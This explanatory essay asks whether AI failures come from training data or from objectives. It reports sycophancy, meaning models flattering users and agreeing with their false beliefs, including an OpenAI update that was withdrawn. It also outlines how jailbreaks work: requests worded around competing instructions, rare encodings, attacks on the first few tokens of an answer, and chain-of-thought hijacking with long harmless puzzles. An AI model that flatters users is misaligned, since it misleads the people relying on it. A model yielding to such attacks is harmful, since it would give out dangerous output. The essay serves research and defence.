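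In the instruction stage, a model learns by predicting the text of example conversations. Much of the flattery seems to come from imitating these conversations, which gives some support to the data explanation. But developers assemble them specifically for this stage, so cleaning the web crawl wouldn't remove them. Other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the conversations, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace that training's indirect influence. They also studied only three fairly small models, which are a limited basis for conclusions about the largest ones.

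### How rewards amplify a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when training optimises a slightly biased reward. In the standard idealised version of reward training, the probability of each answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

A higher β makes training shift the model further towards higher-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction, and β is 1. The weight on agreement becomes 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, compared with 0.7 for correction, so the model agrees 54% of the time after training. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If corrections earned the extra point instead, the rate would fall to 14% when β is 1.

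Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward favours. It has little effect on a question where the model almost never agreed with the mistake before optimisation. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. In this example, it subtracts one point from agreeing answers. They have not yet tested it in training.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question in which a user stated such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

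### Whether biased ratings are bad data

Ratings are data used to define the training objective, so if raters prefer flattery, the fault can be described as a problem with either the data or the reward. Calling it a data problem is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that cleaning the web-scraped data would solve it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) blames the training objective most strongly. It argues that asking people which answer is better always loses information but keeps agreement with the user as a crude sign of quality, so no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy.

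Raters' bias towards agreeable answers seems to vary with how developers collect the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, where crowdworkers imagined themselves as users, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets contain different questions, so the method of rating may not explain the whole difference.

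The same researchers also trained a small Llama model, from the same starting point each time, with an automated judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. This shows that the wording of a reward can cause sycophancy, but the effect was modest. By comparison, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models, with no further training.

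The best-known product failure of this kind is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Most of its tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

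The reward is a plausible main cause, since the model changed quickly and in the direction the new ratings would favour. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company has not published an experiment that changes only the reward.

### Why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, proposes two explanations for jailbreaks, one of which is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Developers train the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can therefore word a harmful request so that refusing it would mean disobeying another instruction that looks harmless.

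Safety training also covers only part of what the model can do. Pretraining teaches a model to read rare languages and unusual encodings, while safety examples are mostly in ordinary prose. The model may then understand a harmful request written in one of these forms but fail to refuse it. A weaker model that can't read the request is safer in this respect.

Neither explanation depends on false or abusive web pages. The web's variety matters for the second because it gives the model abilities that the safety examples don't cover, but accurate pages would teach those abilities just as well. Attacks designed around both ideas worked well, which supports them, but the researchers could not test either cause directly because they could not retrain the commercial models.

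*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Even a pretrained model without safety training usually went on to refuse when given the opening words of a refusal, while a safety-trained model that had already begun to comply tended to continue. This is a kind of shortcut. Once an answer begins with an apology, the rest of the refusal follows almost automatically, so there is little pressure during training to change what the model would do later in the answer.

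They then tried two changes, neither of which required a different web crawl. Training a model on answers that began badly and turned into refusals made it much harder to attack in this way. Changing the fine-tuning objective to protect the first few tokens helped safety survive later fine-tuning.

Developers have since put more effort into defences around the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Like Progent's checks on agents, they leave the model itself unchanged. In the company's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

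### Different objectives for the same text

Adversarial training showed that changing the training objective could make an image classifier more robust with the same images. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models on the same text, using either ordinary prediction or one of several objectives that accounted for how undesirable each passage was. They ran separate experiments on toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code.

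The best overall method put a "good" or "bad" tag before each training passage and asked for "good" text during use. It reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and made the model more resistant to prompts designed to provoke such output. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

The model still trained on all the toxic text, so how toxic its output is must also depend on what it learns to do with that text. The tags could be considered better data because they add information, but not all the other objectives tested relied on tags. The harmful-text markers that Maini and colleagues later used in larger models work in much the same way.

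### Longer reasoning

Developers can let a reasoning model work for longer before it answers, and this doesn't change its weights. Any resulting change in robustness therefore can't come from the training data.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that many attacks on the company's o1 models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in some cases almost never succeeded. Longer reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous about whether a request was allowed. Some attacks worked by getting the model to think less or to spend its reasoning on something irrelevant.

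*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning made open models more robust when the attacker could not see the reasoning. But it made them less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps, because each extra step was another chance to reveal or produce something harmful.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked models through their reasoning by placing a long, harmless puzzle before a harmful request. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on four commercial reasoning models. Their analysis suggests that the long, harmless reasoning weakened the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. Extra reasoning seems to help when a model uses it to check the request, but an attacker who can choose what the model reasons about may be able to exploit it.
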